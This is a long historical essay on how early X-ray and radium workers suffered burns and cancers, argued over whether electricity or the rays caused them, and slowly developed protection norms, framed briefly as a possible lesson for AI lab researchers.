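# How radiation researchers came to limit their own exposure, and what that suggests about AI labs

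## Why radiation injuries were hard to recognize

X-rays are a kind of light too energetic for the eye to see. They pass through flesh and cast shadows of the bones on a photographic plate. The German physicist Wilhelm Röntgen discovered them in November 1895. Three years later, Marie and Pierre Curie reported radium, a metal that gives off penetrating radiation on its own. Both can burn the skin and cause cancer many years later, and most of the first people they injured worked with them. Those injuries led, over most of a century, to radiation protection, the habits, rules and numerical limits that now govern X-ray rooms and nuclear plants.

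Practitioners, meaning people who develop or operate a technology as a profession, wrote the early radiation protection rules and were also the first to need them. Researchers at AI labs, who work with new models before the public does, may be in a similar position, and the history of radiation protection is long enough to show how that can turn out.

### Standing in the beam

An early X-ray tube was a glass bulb with most of the air pumped out. A high voltage drove electrons through the bulb at great speed, and they produced X-rays where they struck the glass or a metal target. Röntgen's supply was 40,000 to 60,000 volts, according to *Pandora's Box* (Lindell, 2019), a history by a Swedish radiation-protection scientist. Other laboratories already had similar high-voltage coils and tubes, so they could repeat the experiment at once. Newspapers reported the discovery in the first week of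 January 1896, and by the end of February people were taking X-ray pictures all over the world.

The rays left the tube in every direction, and AuntMinnie's *Moments in Radiology History* describes mounts that gave the user no protection. To take a radiograph, operators put the patient between the tube and a photographic plate and waited, sometimes for a very long time. In *Characteristics of a First-Generation X-Ray System*, Kemerink, Dierichs and colleagues (2011) tested an apparatus from about 1896 on a specimen of a hand. The picture took 90 minutes and gave the skin a dose of about 74 milligrays (the gray is the modern unit for the radiation energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue). Modern equipment needed 21 milliseconds and 0.05 milligrays.

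The other method was fluoroscopy, in which the operator looked at a screen that glowed where the rays hit it. In March 1896 Thomas Edison published a version with the screen built into a viewer held up to the eyes. It showed a moving image immediately, with no plate to develop, but the operator had to face the tube throughout the examination, with only the patient in between. Lindell reports many injuries from Edison's device, particularly among observers fascinated by the sight of their own hands.

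X-rays spread out from their source, so a researcher's dose depended heavily on distance. Because intensity falls with the square of the distance, a hand 10 centimeters from the source receives nine times the dose it would receive at 30 centimeters.

Early operators held a hand between the X-ray tube and the screen because it was the quickest way to check the rays. The small amount of gas left in the tube changed with heat and use, which changed the rays' "hardness", or power to penetrate. Hard rays passed through flesh and bone alike and gave a flat picture, while soft rays barely got through the flesh. AuntMinnie describes a doctor warming up the tube and judging it ready once the finger bones appeared, after which the patient took the place of the hand. A busy operator did this many times a day. The soft tubes that the test was meant to catch were the worst ones to test by hand, since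 soft rays deposit most of their energy in the skin.

In 1902, the French physicist Louis Benoist designed a substitute for the hand, a small disc with silver foil at its center and aluminum steps of different thicknesses around it. The operator judged the hardness of the rays by comparing the silver with the aluminum on the screen. But the hand was cheaper and always available. In 1903, the Hamburg radiologist Heinrich Albers-Schönberg still found it necessary to tell colleagues that using their hands this way was dangerous, according to Lambert's *Radiation*, a chapter on early warnings published by the European Environment Agency.

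### Burns and cancers

Ionizing radiation has enough energy to knock electrons out of atoms. In tissue, some of these electrons break chemical bonds, including bonds in DNA. Others split water into reactive fragments that damage DNA. Cells repair most of this damage within hours. When repair fails, the effect depends on whether the cell dies or survives.

A badly damaged cell usually dies when it next tries to divide. The body can spare a few cells, but if a dose kills enough of the dividing cells at the base of the skin, the surface wears away without being replaced, and the skin reddens, peels, blisters or ulcerates. Hair falls out when the follicles stop producing it. These injuries, called tissue reactions, appear only above a certain dose and grow more severe as the dose rises. *Early X-ray workers* (Kemerink, van Engelshoven and colleagues, 2015) puts the start of reddening at about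 2 Gy in a single exposure and ulceration at about 24 Gy, with hair loss and peeling in between.

A cell that survives with its DNA wrongly repaired may cause no harm, or it may begin a line of cells that becomes a cancer years later. If it is a sperm or egg cell, it may pass a mutation to a child. Experiments on flies and mice show this clearly, but studies of the children of Japanese atomic-bomb survivors have found no clear increase in mutations. A larger dose makes these effects more likely but has little bearing on how severe they are. A cancer that follows a modest exposure can be as deadly as one that follows a large exposure, and most people with the same exposure never get one. Specialists call these effects stochastic, meaning governed by chance. Most modern regulation relies on the linear no-threshold model, which came much later and assumes that the probability of these effects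 rises in proportion to dose, with no harmless level.

The distinction explains how careful physicians could look for harm and find none. *Early victims of X-rays* (Sansare, Khanna and Karjodkar, 2011) mentions a Dr. Williams who reported in 1897 that he had examined about 250 patients without seeing any harmful effect. He would have seen none if every patient stayed below the dose that reddens skin. His observation had no bearing on cancer, which could not yet have appeared. Even later, any extra cancers among 250 people with small exposures would probably have been too few to notice among the ordinary cases.

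### Latency

Even burns appear some time after the exposure that causes them, a delay called latency. In February 1896 a Dr. Dudley of Vanderbilt University let a colleague fix an X-ray tube half an inch from his hair and run it for an hour. According to Sansare and colleagues, the hair under the tube fell out 21 days later. A Swedish newspaper that Lindell quotes described a 17-year-old in Berlin whom a doctor had used for X-ray experiments almost daily for four weeks. The boy's face turned red-brown, hair fell from his temples, and a patch of skin the size of a plate came loose on his back. Neither he nor the people assisting had noticed anything wrong during the sessions.

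Radiation injuries were hard to recognize partly because X-rays cannot be felt. Röntgen reported that an eye placed near the tube detects nothing. Lambert writes that people in those years assumed that something they could not sense could not harm them. When a sore appeared, days after an exposure the person had not felt, other causes seemed more obvious. One employee of a Boston tube maker, whose job included testing tubes, blamed chemicals for the itching and burning in his left hand.

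Cancers caused by radiation develop years after exposure. Leukemia appears soonest. Among people exposed once, excess cases begin after about two years and are most frequent at around five to ten. Excess cases of solid tumors, such as those of the lung, breast or bowel, rarely appear before ten years and may take forty or more.

The best figures on the pioneers' injuries are for skin damage. Kemerink and colleagues used a German book of honor, which commemorates people who died from radiation work, to trace nearly 200 X-ray users who had died of skin cancer. Where the records gave dates, the median time from starting X-ray work was 6 years to chronic dermatitis (lasting inflammation of the skin), 17 years to skin cancer or the loss of a first finger, and 31 years to death. The times varied widely. One man who began at 15 died at 81, after more than a hundred operations. The figures cover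 only fatal cases, so they do not describe everyone whose hands were burned.

Early estimates of latency are also too short when harm develops slowly. In 1911 a German physician, O. Hesse, collected the known cases and found an average of 9 years from first exposure to cancer, about half the later figure. People had worked with X-rays for only 15 years, so Hesse could find only cancers that had developed within that time. Any count of a delayed harm will have the same bias if it is made while the technology is new.

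Workers' own experience was also a poor guide. Several operators in the book of honor believed they were insensitive to X-rays because they had worked for years without a serious injury. Some developed dermatitis long after reducing their exposure, and stopping work then did little good because the harmful dose had come much earlier.

A doctor could suspect X-rays when a skin cancer appeared on an X-ray operator's hand, but leukemia looks the same whatever causes it. Individual doctors could not have connected it with radiation by examining their own patients. That required counting cases among exposed people and comparing them with cases among others. Doll (1995), in *Hazards of ionising radiation*, points out that in 1895 epidemiology dealt almost entirely with infectious disease, and nobody began to quantify the radiation risks to humans until half a century later.

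### Measuring a dose

Dose is the amount of radiation that the body or a part of it receives. For thirty years practitioners had no good way to state it, so they recorded exposure time in minutes. In the Kemerink experiment, which used 1896 equipment, a 90-minute X-ray of a hand gave a dose of about 74 milligrays, far too little to redden skin. In the summer of 1896 a Boston tube maker, G. A. Frei, reported that ten or fifteen minutes a day for about a week, a similar total time, had turned his hand brown, then blue, and raised blisters. Sansare and colleagues assume that blistered skin requires at least 15 Gy (15,000 milligrays), which would make Frei's dose about 200 times larger. Neither figure is exact, but the tube and its distance from the body could clearly matter more than exposure time.

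The first common measure of radiation exposure was the erythema dose, the amount that just reddens skin. It lasted because anyone could use it without instruments, but it varied with the person and the hardness of the rays, and the result took days to appear. It also measured only prompt injury. Standard-setters later based the tolerance dose, the exposure they believed a worker could take indefinitely, on fractions of the erythema dose, and so on a harm that occurs only above a threshold.

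Chemical indicators helped a little. Between 1902 and 1907 several makers sold materials that changed color under X-rays, but these too were calibrated against skin. One standard color matched the dose that makes hair fall out, which *The skin dose of pelvic radiographs since 1896* (Kemerink, Kütterer and colleagues, 2019) puts at about 3.9 Gy. In 1928 an international congress adopted the roentgen (R), a unit that didn't depend on anyone's body. It defines exposure by the electric charge the rays set free in a given quantity of air, which an instrument can measure on the spot. The sievert (Sv), in general use since about 1981, is a unit of absorbed dose weighted for biological harm. For X-rays, 100 R is very roughly 1 Sv, or 1,000 millisieverts (mSv).

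The scale below shows whole-body doses. *Real‐time, ray casting‐based scatter dose estimation for c‐arm x‐ray system* gives the figures for natural background and for heart specialists who stand near the beam. The workers' limit comes from Lambert.

| Whole-body dose | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|
| 0.06 mSv | A chest X-ray |
| 2.4 mSv | A year of natural background radiation |
| Up to 3.5 mSv | A year's extra dose for a cardiologist working beside X-ray beams |
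| 20 mSv | The present yearly limit for workers in much of the world |
| 100 mSv | Adds somewhat under one percentage point to the lifetime risk of cancer |
| 500 to 1,000 mSv at once | Mild radiation sickness |
| About 5,000 mSv at once | Kills roughly half of those exposed |

The harm a radiation dose does depends on how much of the body receives it. Five grays to the whole body can kill within weeks, chiefly by destroying the bone marrow, but the same dose to a hand only reddens the skin temporarily. Kemerink and van Engelshoven's group estimate that the skin-cancer victims must generally have received doses on the order of 17 Gy at once or 69 Gy spread over time, and often more. They went back to work after their fingers had received many times the dose that would have killed them if it had reached the whole body.

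### Two expectations about people who share the risk

A hazard norm is a profession's shared rule, written or not, about which exposures to a danger are acceptable, whether or not the law backs it. Operators routinely checked tubes with a bare hand, which their hazard norm allowed. In 1903, Albers-Schönberg was trying to change that norm without any law behind him.

One could expect people who share a danger to tighten their norms early, because they are present for the exposure, suffer the injuries themselves, and have the training to trace the cause. William Rollins, a Boston dentist, burned his hand with X-rays and spent much of the rest of his life urging others to be careful. If his case is typical, we should find that the early rules came from injured practitioners, protected operators before patients, and dealt with burns long before cancers.

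It is about as plausible that researchers would explain away their injuries, because their income and reputations depended on radiation. They had reason to treat an injury as part of the job or blame it on someone's clumsiness. Because the harm took time to appear, most of the people still working at any moment had not yet shown it, which made these explanations easier to believe. *Radiation Evangelists*, a history of the early enthusiasts for X-rays and radium, depicts them as preachers of the new rays who fought off skeptics and ended as martyrs. Time magazine once described X-ray specialists as "reconciled" to the thickened skin of their hands. Many had stopped wearing lead-filled gloves because Mayo Clinic doctors said ordinary leather was enough, advice that Mayo radiologists later tested and withdrew. If this view is right, injured researchers would keep working and blame something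 else, and safety rules would come only after deaths or outside pressure.

Both expectations are inferred from an exposed worker's situation and need to be checked against what happened. One person can fit both. Frei noticed the damage after about a week and stopped experimenting on his own hands when the swelling kept growing. A few days later, with the skin peeling, he needed to test three tubes and used the same hand. He then published an account for others in the trade that included this lapse.

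## Burned hands and the dispute over their cause, 1896 to 1903

Frei knew that testing X-ray tubes had hurt his hand, but in 1896 nobody could be sure which part of the work had done it. A running tube gave off X-rays, but it also charged the air around it, threw small sparks, made ozone and grew warm. By 1898 most people who wrote about the injuries blamed the electricity, and opinion shifted toward the rays only after experiments in 1900 and 1901. The cause mattered to anyone who wanted to keep working, because a screen that drains away electric charge may let X-rays through.

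### The first reports

AuntMinnie quotes the Boston radiologist Percy Brown, who wrote in 1936 that investigators began to suspect some ill effect within 90 days of Röntgen's discovery. John Daniel, the physicist who had fixed the tube beside Dudley's head at Vanderbilt, was probably the first to print a case. In *The X-Rays*, a letter to *Science*, Daniel (1896) explained that he had agreed to look for a bullet in a child's head and that Dudley had offered himself for a trial run. The photographic plate showed nothing. Three weeks later Daniel noticed the bald patch, two inches wide, before Dudley did. Neither man had heard of X-rays affecting the body, and for some time they could not explain the hair loss. Dudley suffered no lasting harm, according to Vanderbilt University's *Looking Back* (2012).

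Daniel guessed that the rays had done the damage by behaving like an electric current. Röntgen had suggested that X-rays might be lengthwise vibrations of the ether, the medium that physicists then believed carried light, and Daniel thought such a vibration would be hard to tell from a current. People already removed unwanted hair by sending a current to the root through a needle. He thought the small sparks that had jumped from the tube to Dudley's hair were too slight to matter. Later writers treated the rays and electricity as rival explanations and argued about which was right.

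The public saw little reason to worry about X-rays. Edison gave his first X-ray demonstration in New York in May 1896, and Smithsonian Magazine's *Clarence Dally The Man Who Gave Thomas Edison X-Ray Vision* describes hundreds of people queuing to see their own bones. Lambert notes that Edison reported trouble with his eyes that same year and cautioned against too much exposure. Edison was also trying to make a household lamp that used X-rays to light a fluorescent coating, but he gave it up when his assistant Clarence Dally began to lose his hair and develop ulcers. AuntMinnieEurope's *Was Clarence Dally a radiology martyr or victim* quotes Edison's conclusion that it "would not be a very popular kind of light". Dally died of his injuries in 1904.

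Exhibitors received some of the heaviest exposures. *Human Tissues Injured by Constant Contact*, an article in the trade paper *The Phonoscope*, describes the injuries of William Paley, an electrician who ran X-ray shows at Asbury Park and in Pennsylvania in the summer and early fall of 1896. Paley held each object in front of the screen with his left hand. In early August his fingers itched and blistered, within a week the skin peeled, and a month after the first redness his nails began to fall off. He switched hands, and his right forefinger was injured in the same way. Toward the end he let visitors hold the objects, which exposed their fingers instead of his. The man who had run the Pennsylvania show before him had suffered the same injuries. Lindell mentions a caretaker named Andersson who demonstrated an X-ray machine without protection at the Stockholm exhibition and more or less ruined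 his hands.

Doctors and their patients also suffered burns. One physician's hands became inflamed in 1896, and by 1897 the condition was chronic. A woman who had three exposures over the liver, of 20, 30 and 35 minutes, developed burns two days later, and the surface eventually sloughed away. Yet many people saw nothing wrong. The Phonoscope printed a practitioner's assurance that he had taken nearly 500 pictures without seeing a burn, even on sensitive patients, except for something he had noticed after several hours' use of the fluoroscope.

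Hair loss even looked useful. In Vienna, Leopold Freund irradiated a child whose back was covered in hair, and the hair fell out. He presented the case to a medical society in January 1897. Hair removal became one of the most lucrative early uses of X-rays, according to *Radiation Evangelists*, so some practitioners could charge for an effect that others caused by accident.

### The other suspects

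Nikola Tesla, the electrical inventor, suggested that hot particles from inside the tube might be entering the skin, or that ozone and other chemicals formed around the tube were attacking it. Others blamed ultraviolet light, or thought the rays drove bacteria into the tissues, and recommended covering the skin with Vaseline. Pusey and Caldwell (1903) reviewed these ideas in an American textbook, *The Practical Application of the Röntgen Rays in Therapeutics and Diagnosis*, and found little support for most of them. Ozone bleaches hair yellow, but hair exposed to X-rays turned white. T. Caspar Gilchrist, a Johns Hopkins physician, had a chemist test peeling skin from a burned hand for platinum, the metal of the tube's target, and the chemist found none. Skin covered with Vaseline or paraffin burned as readily as bare skin.

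Two more explanations placed the fault with the operator or the patient. One was bad technique, such as setting the tube too close or running it too long. The other was "idiosyncrasy", an unusual sensitivity in the person burned. Neither ruled out the rays or the electricity as the physical cause, but each could make an injury seem exceptional. Both also mattered in court. By 1898, German courts were hearing charges of negligent injury from X-rays, with physicians as expert advisers. That July, a New York medical journal discussed malpractice suits amid calls for doctors to judge such cases before the courts did. A defendant could argue that the patient's abnormal sensitivity, rather than negligence, explained the burn.

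### Why electricity was the favorite

Doctors had been treating patients with electric currents for decades, and many of the first X-ray therapists came from that field. They knew that currents affected skin and hair, while physicists were still debating what X-rays were.

Experiments also showed that electrical discharges could cause similar injuries. In December 1897 the Harvard Crimson's *X-Ray Burn* reported that the physicist John Trowbridge had produced the same injury with brush discharges, the faint leakage of electricity from a high-voltage conductor into the air. The article took this as a sign that X-rays were not necessarily to blame. Freund and his Vienna colleague Schiff, who adopted the electrical explanation around 1898, produced an effect resembling X-ray damage in a rabbit by exposing it to direct discharges from an induction coil. Rollins, the Boston dentist, held his hand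 near a tube whose resistance was too high for current to pass, and some days later the skin became inflamed.

These results made it plausible that electricity could injure skin, but they could not show that it had injured the people who worked with live tubes. Rollins also regularly worked with tubes that did run, so the inflammation in his test may have been the delayed effect of an earlier session. He concluded that electricity could burn but added that this did not weaken the case against X-rays.

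The electrical view also favored static machines over induction coils, the two devices practitioners used to power their tubes. An induction coil delivered a rapid series of strong pulses, while a static machine's spinning plates gave a much weaker but steadier current. Frei, who sold static machines and had burned his own hand that summer, published "X-rays Harmless with the Static Machine" in December 1896. Thomson, an engineer at General Electric and the leading advocate of the view that the rays did the damage, had developed a competing induction coil. Both men had a commercial interest in the dispute, although Thomson was also arguing that his own company's line of business produced something dangerous.

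*Injurious Effects of the Roentgen Rays*, an 1898 article in the American X-Ray Journal, still rated static machines as less likely to do harm. It concluded that X-rays give off no appreciable heat and therefore do not burn, and that the electric currents act directly on the tissues. It advised using a grounded aluminum screen, wired to the earth to drain away charge, whenever the tube had to be within twelve inches of the body. Static machines may well have caused fewer burns, but the weaker current they sent through the tube also produced fewer X-rays, so a better safety record would have fitted either theory.

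The grounded aluminum screen could mislead in the same way. Charles Leonard, who took X-ray pictures at the University of Pennsylvania's hospital, believed it gave "absolute protection". Aluminum lets most X-rays through but absorbs some of the soft ones that burn skin. A screen could therefore have prevented a few burns whether or not it was grounded, and its users would have taken this as proof that electricity caused the burns.

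### Thomson's two fingers

Thomson tested this on himself in the fall of 1896 by holding the little finger of his left hand about an inch and a half from the target of a tube for half an hour. Nine days later a severe burn began to develop. Lambert says the exposure lasted several days, but Thomson's account, as Pusey and Caldwell quote it, describes a single sitting.

Thomson's tube gave him evidence about what had caused the burn. It was made of blue glass, with a small clear window beside the spot where the electrons struck. The blue glass was dense enough to stop X-rays, but Thomson thought ultraviolet light would pass through it. Only the part of his finger opposite the clear window burned, and the injury had a sharp edge. He had seen no sparks reach his hand, and he had spent time around electrical equipment with far stronger brush discharges without ever getting a burn like this one.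 The New York Press' *Danger Lies in the X Rays* carried the news on November 30. The next day, Thomson wrote to the Boston surgeon Ernest Codman about two workers at Edison's laboratory who had to stop X-ray work because of injuries to their hands and arms.

One could still object that charge might have gathered differently near the window. Thomson answered this with a second experiment, published in 1898, on the adjacent finger. He wrapped it in sheet lead with a small opening and divided the opening with a strip of tinfoil. He left one half bare and covered the other with two layers of aluminum foil. All the metals touched, so they were in the same electrical condition. If charge caused the burns, the skin under the aluminum should have fared about the same as the skin under the lead or tin. If X-rays caused them, the skin under the aluminum should have burned, because aluminum is nearly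 transparent to the rays. Small burns appeared on the bare skin and beneath the aluminum.

Leonard replied in the same journal that investigators must "first eliminate all causes" known to produce similar injuries under other conditions. That might be ordinary scientific caution in a laboratory, but applied to a possible danger it meant that X-rays would count as harmless, and operators would keep standing in the beam, until every familiar alternative had been excluded. Thomson's second finger experiment had gone a long way toward meeting this demand, since it was designed to exclude electricity. But it was a test on one man, who had made up his mind two years earlier and had a commercial interest, and the electrical view remained the majority view.

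Pusey and Caldwell later reported a version of the experiment on guinea pigs. They laid the animal on a sheet of lead and covered its head and front third with lead and the rest of its trunk with aluminum. All three sheets touched and were grounded through a water pipe. They exposed the animal to X-rays for an hour and a half with the target five inches away. Ten days later the hair came out under the aluminum and a burn developed, while the skin under the lead stayed normal. A second guinea pig gave the same result. They also noted that they had never grounded the lead masks that protected their patients, and that burns always stopped at the edge of the lead.

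### Counting the burned

Other people tried to settle the matter by collecting cases. Gilchrist found 23 in the medical literature by February 1897. That May, N. Stone Scott, an Ohio physician, reported 69. Scott also looked for people who had injuries to internal organs but not to the skin over them. He found six possible cases, but the evidence was not conclusive in any of them.

Scott left the question of cause to "the electricians". But Heber Robarts, founder and editor of the American X-Ray Journal, which published Scott's collection, could find no rational ground for believing that X-rays had "ever injured in any instance human tissue". According to *Radiation Evangelists*, X-rays later gave Robarts cancer, he took up radium partly in the hope of treating it, and the radiation killed him.

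In 1898 the Röntgen Society in London began its own inquiry into X-ray injuries, and Albers-Schönberg started a German one in imitation the same year. The British results, which appeared in 1899, were inconclusive, and so was a report on the German survey at a Paris congress in July 1900.

The surveys probably could not have settled the cause. Everyone in them had been near a running tube and so had been exposed to the rays and the electricity together. Adding more cases could not separate the effects of the two, as Thomson's experiment with lead and aluminum could. The surveys might have been more useful for finding out how long and how close an exposure had to be before it did harm, but few physicians had carefully recorded the distance from the tube, and none could measure the tube's output.

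### Vienna and Boston, 1900 to 1901

In October 1900 Robert Kienböck, a physician at a Vienna sanatorium, presented experiments on how X-rays act on the skin to the city's medical society. He argued that the rays themselves caused the effects. This was difficult to argue in Vienna, where Schiff and Freund were leading figures in radiology and Freund had published a long defense of the electrical view that summer.

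An experiment on bacteria seemed to support the electrical explanation. One culture sat in the X-rays beneath a grounded aluminum sheet, which kept the static charge away from it. The other sat uncovered in the charge near the cathode, the negative end of the tube, and its bacteria died. Kienböck pointed out that the aluminum had also kept out sunlight, which had probably killed the uncovered bacteria.

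Bacteria were a poor guide to the danger X-rays posed to people. In 1901 F. Robert Zeit, of Northwestern University, exposed several species to X-rays for up to 48 hours at a distance of two centimeters, and they grew as usual. A much shorter exposure would have badly injured human skin.

Walther Scholtz, at the University of Königsberg, confirmed Kienböck's work in a thesis finished in June 1901. By then Rollins had published his own evidence in Boston, in an article of February 14, 1901, titled "X-Light Kills". He put guinea pigs in a grounded metal cage, to keep electric charge from reaching them, and exposed them to a tube for two hours a day. One died after eight days and another after eleven. The exposure also killed the fetus of a pregnant animal.

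Two weeks later the same journal printed Codman's reply, "No Practical Danger from the X-ray". Codman, who took X-ray pictures at Boston's Children's Hospital, objected to the headline but did not dispute the deaths. He wrote that the daily use of X-rays in large hospitals without harm deserved blacker type than the death of two guinea pigs.

Codman had a point about patients. The guinea pigs had been exposed for about 16 and 22 hours, far longer than almost any patient would be. Someone who ran tubes every working day could reach that many hours within weeks, though usually from farther away and over a much larger body. The safety record of hospital patients was therefore weak evidence that the people who took their pictures were safe.

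Rollins then proposed a test of whether a tube was safe to work beside. The operator enclosed the tube in shielding and left a photographic plate outside. If the plate had not fogged after seven minutes, the shielding was good enough. Lambert regards this as the first suggested tolerance dose for X-rays. The seven-minute limit had no biological basis, and plates differed in sensitivity. But the test gave a result the same day, without waiting for skin to redden, and it made protection depend on the tube's housing rather than the operator's judgment. Rollins also recommended lead-lined tube housings, narrower beams, and shields for the parts of a patient that the doctor did not need to see.

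Few colleagues took this up. According to Lambert, Rollins published more than 200 papers between 1900 and 1904 urging physicians to use the smallest possible exposure. By 1902 he was complaining that neither manufacturers nor other practitioners were listening. He never presented his work at professional meetings, which probably limited its influence. The electrical view also persisted despite the evidence against it. The 1903 edition of the leading American textbook on X-rays, by Francis Williams, still recommended a grounded aluminum screen for patients. In April 1901 Margaret Sharpe, a London X-ray therapist, had asked the Röntgen Society whether its members agreed even on the nature of the force they were using. She said she had reached definite conclusions herself but that they might not survive the evening's discussion.

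### Were some people more sensitive?

Once the rays had become the main suspected cause of the burns, the dispute turned to whether some people were more susceptible than others. Kienböck held that all healthy people react to X-rays in the same way, so a burn meant too much radiation. Pusey and Caldwell called this mischievous. They estimated that doctors had made millions of exposures, many of them long enough to be dangerous, but that the literature contained only about 170 burns. They concluded that most people were resistant and a few were unusually susceptible.

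The figure of 170 comes from Codman's *A study of the cases of accidental X-ray burns hitherto recorded* (1902). A year after his reply to Rollins, Codman had gathered every published case he could find. He could tell when the first sign appeared in 70 of them. Nine of those people noticed a sign within a day, but 36, just over half, noticed nothing for more than a week.

Codman also tried to compare doses by using the inverse-square rule to convert each exposure into the equivalent number of minutes at one inch from the tube. For a person exposed for 30 minutes at 19.68 inches, the equivalent was 30 divided by 19.68 squared, or 0.08 minutes, which is about five seconds. At the other extreme, 60 minutes at half an inch was equivalent to 240 minutes. Taken literally, these figures meant that the first person was about 3,000 times as sensitive as the second.

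Codman warned that the records rarely showed whether the distance was measured from the target or from the glass, and that adding an inch for the radius of the tube would cut the 240 minutes to about 27. His table also left out the strength of the tube. Pusey and Caldwell accepted that the strength must have varied, but they doubted that it could have varied by a factor of 3,000, or even 300. Among their own patients, whom they treated as uniformly as they could, they rarely saw more than a fourfold difference in sensitivity.

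That fourfold figure is the best evidence in the dispute, and it weakens their argument from the 170 burns. If people differ in sensitivity by only a factor of four, most of the spread in Codman's table must have come from the tubes and from poor records. Many of the "dangerous" exposures that harmed nobody were probably weak, and many burns never reached a journal. The differences in sensitivity were real, but practitioners could easily blame them for injuries caused by dose.

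### Radium

Radium burned people without a coil, sparks or high voltage. In the fall of 1900 two Germans, Otto Walkhoff and the chemist Friedrich Giesel, reported that radium acted on the skin. Pierre Curie repeated the effect on his own arm. Henri Becquerel, the French physicist who had discovered radioactivity in 1896, developed an ulcer after carrying a small flask of radium close to his body. He and Curie published their observations together in June 1901. Pusey and Caldwell cited Becquerel's ulcer as evidence that radium's rays and X-rays were closely related forms of energy. The ulcer also counted against the idea that such burns required an electrical discharge.

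By 1903 doctors, manufacturers and professional societies recognized X-ray protection as a problem but dealt with it poorly. Radium protection hardly existed, even though Giesel, Becquerel and Curie had reported their injuries openly and nobody seriously disputed the cause.

Radium's scarcity probably explains much of the difference. The Curies did not purify a tenth of a gram of radium chloride until March 1902, and other researchers worked with small samples. A basic X-ray outfit, by contrast, cost about £30 in 1896, and thousands of people could buy one. Radium therefore had few victims in its first years, and several of those had burned themselves deliberately. Radium burns also led to no lawsuits like those that had made X-ray burns expensive for doctors.

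Some doctors also saw promise in the burns. If radium could destroy healthy skin, it might destroy diseased skin, and in 1902 the French physician Henri Danlos reported using it to cure lupus, a tuberculosis of the skin. X-ray therapists reasoned the same way, and the English practitioner John Hall-Edwards considered a limited amount of dermatitis essential to successful treatment. Newspapers admired radium's glow. *Radiation Evangelists* quotes a Boston Globe report on a demonstration at the Smithsonian. The report described radium's light as "cold and harmless" and said that people could pick the substance up "with impunity".

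Radium was harder to guard against, too. An operator could switch off an X-ray tube, or enclose it in a lead box and use it through a small opening. Radium never stopped emitting, chemists had to handle it to purify it, and it gave off a radioactive gas, now called radon, that they breathed. A sore on the arm was a sign of exposure from handling radium, but not from breathing the gas. Lambert dates the recognition that radium needed controls to about 1920.

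## Cancer, martyrs and the first written rules, 1902 to 1921

By 1903 most people who worked with X-rays accepted that the rays caused the burns, and doctors had already found the first cancer. On October 21, 1902, a Dr. Frieben presented the case to the Medical Society of Hamburg. The patient had spent four years testing X-ray tubes with his own hands at a local factory that made them. His arms, face and chest had darkened, and his skin was chronically inflamed. The inflammation turned into open ulcers and then into a cancer, which spread to the nearby lymph nodes within a few months.

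Other workers soon developed tumors on hands that already had chronic dermatitis. These tended to be highly malignant, presumably, Doll writes, because the exposure continued after the cancer had begun. Hesse (1911) listed 54 cases of X-ray cancer. The list did not include cancers that followed X-ray treatment of lupus, because doctors believed that lupus often became cancerous anyway. In the foreword, Paul Krause, who directed the Bonn clinic where Hesse worked, described X-ray cancer as a new and avoidable occupational disease that was killing doctors in Germany and abroad.

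### Dally, Fleischman and Dodd

Clarence Dally, Edison's assistant, blew the glass for X-ray tubes and tested them with his left hand. When that hand became swollen and painful, he switched to the right, according to AuntMinnieEurope. In about 1901 surgeons amputated his cancerous left arm just below the shoulder. The New York Times' *C.M. Dally Dies A Martyr To Science* (1904) reports that he lost the little finger of his right hand in November 1902, three more fingers in June 1903, and then the whole arm after two more operations that fall did not stop the disease. He wore artificial arms for one week before he became too ill to use them, and died in early October 1904.

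His surgeon, W. B. Graves, had discussed the case in the New York World's *Edison Fears Hidden Perils of the X-Rays* (1903). Graves considered Dally a martyr to science and said that no doctor had ever charged him a cent. He also said that X-rays were no danger in medicine when experienced people handled them, but few people can have had more experience than Dally, who had tested tubes daily for years. Graves expected no further trouble as long as Dally stayed away from X-rays, but Dally died 14 months later.

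Edison told the same reporter that he had warned Dally after Edison's own left eye went out of focus. He said Dally had carried on out of enthusiasm, with the most powerful tube he could find. Edison was describing an injury to his own employee, and his account may make Dally sound more reckless than he was. Edison also said that he had given up X-ray experiments only two years before the interview, which would be about five years after Dally first went to Graves. He kept Dally on the payroll when Dally could no longer work.

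Elizabeth Fleischman began taking X-rays in San Francisco because her brother-in-law, a physician, wanted them for his practice. She became known for her X-rays of soldiers wounded in the Philippines during the Spanish-American War. Her fingers ulcerated and grew warts, and ointments and washes did no lasting good. She died in 1905, and AuntMinnie describes her as the first woman reported to have died from taking medical X-rays.

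Walter Dodd, the apothecary and photographer at Massachusetts General Hospital, became its X-ray operator in 1896 and needed skin grafts within two years. He then went to medical school, qualified in 1908 and continued to work with X-rays. By the time he died of cancer in December 1916, he had undergone more than 50 operations.

Another American, Mihran Kassabian, hid his injuries for eight years because he feared they would bring radiology into disrepute. AuntMinnieEurope reports that he entered the hospital for his first operation under an assumed name. He died in 1910. His colleagues could have learned a good deal from his injuries if he had been open about them.

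Knowing the danger did not always help either. In December 1896 Wolfram Fuchs, who ran an X-ray laboratory in Chicago, published advice to keep exposures short and the tube at least 12 inches from the body. He had already made more than 1,400 examinations, according to the International Day of Radiology's *The Story of Radiology* (2013). Short exposures protected the people he examined, but he was present for every examination. Surgeons amputated his fingers and thumbs, and he died of cancer in 1907.

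### Counting the dead

Percy Brown, a Boston radiologist, profiled 27 people in *American Martyrs to Science Through the Roentgen Rays* in 1936. In April of that year, the German Röntgen Society unveiled a monument in Hamburg, beside the hospital where Albers-Schönberg had worked. It listed 169 people from 15 countries, including 39 Americans. By 1959 it listed 360. Brown's name was added after he died in 1950.

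The book of honor that accompanies the monument contains 404 biographies, and Kemerink and colleagues added eight Dutch victims. Of the 392 people whose profession they could establish, 253 were medical doctors, 57 were technicians and 38 were engineers. Skin cancer caused 71 percent of the deaths with a known cause, and blood diseases caused 20 percent. Nine people died of electric shock from their equipment. The victims lost about nine and a half years of life on average, but nearly a quarter of those in the calculation outlived the normal expectancy for their age, often after many operations.

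These lists include only deaths that somebody attributed to radiation. Of the 130 deaths with a stated cause on the first Hamburg list, two were from leukemia. Specialists were still unsure in the 1930s whether radiation caused leukemia, so a radiologist who died of it could easily have been left off the list. Later studies of death rates settled the question. The lists also depended on who collected the names. Germany had 20 names on the monument in 1936 and 71 in the later book.

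To calculate the risk of dying from radiation injury, Kemerink's group needed to know how many people had used X-rays, which nobody had recorded. They estimated the number by looking for known victims in the membership lists of radiological societies. If a list contains a third of the victims then working in a country, it probably contains about a third of all the X-ray users there, so the total is about three times the membership. This gave roughly 270 American users in 1900 and 610 in 1903, or some 118 newcomers a year. About 2.5 of each year's newcomers eventually died of radiation injury, a risk of 2.1 percent. The same method gave 1.3 percent for Germans who began between 1905 and 1908.

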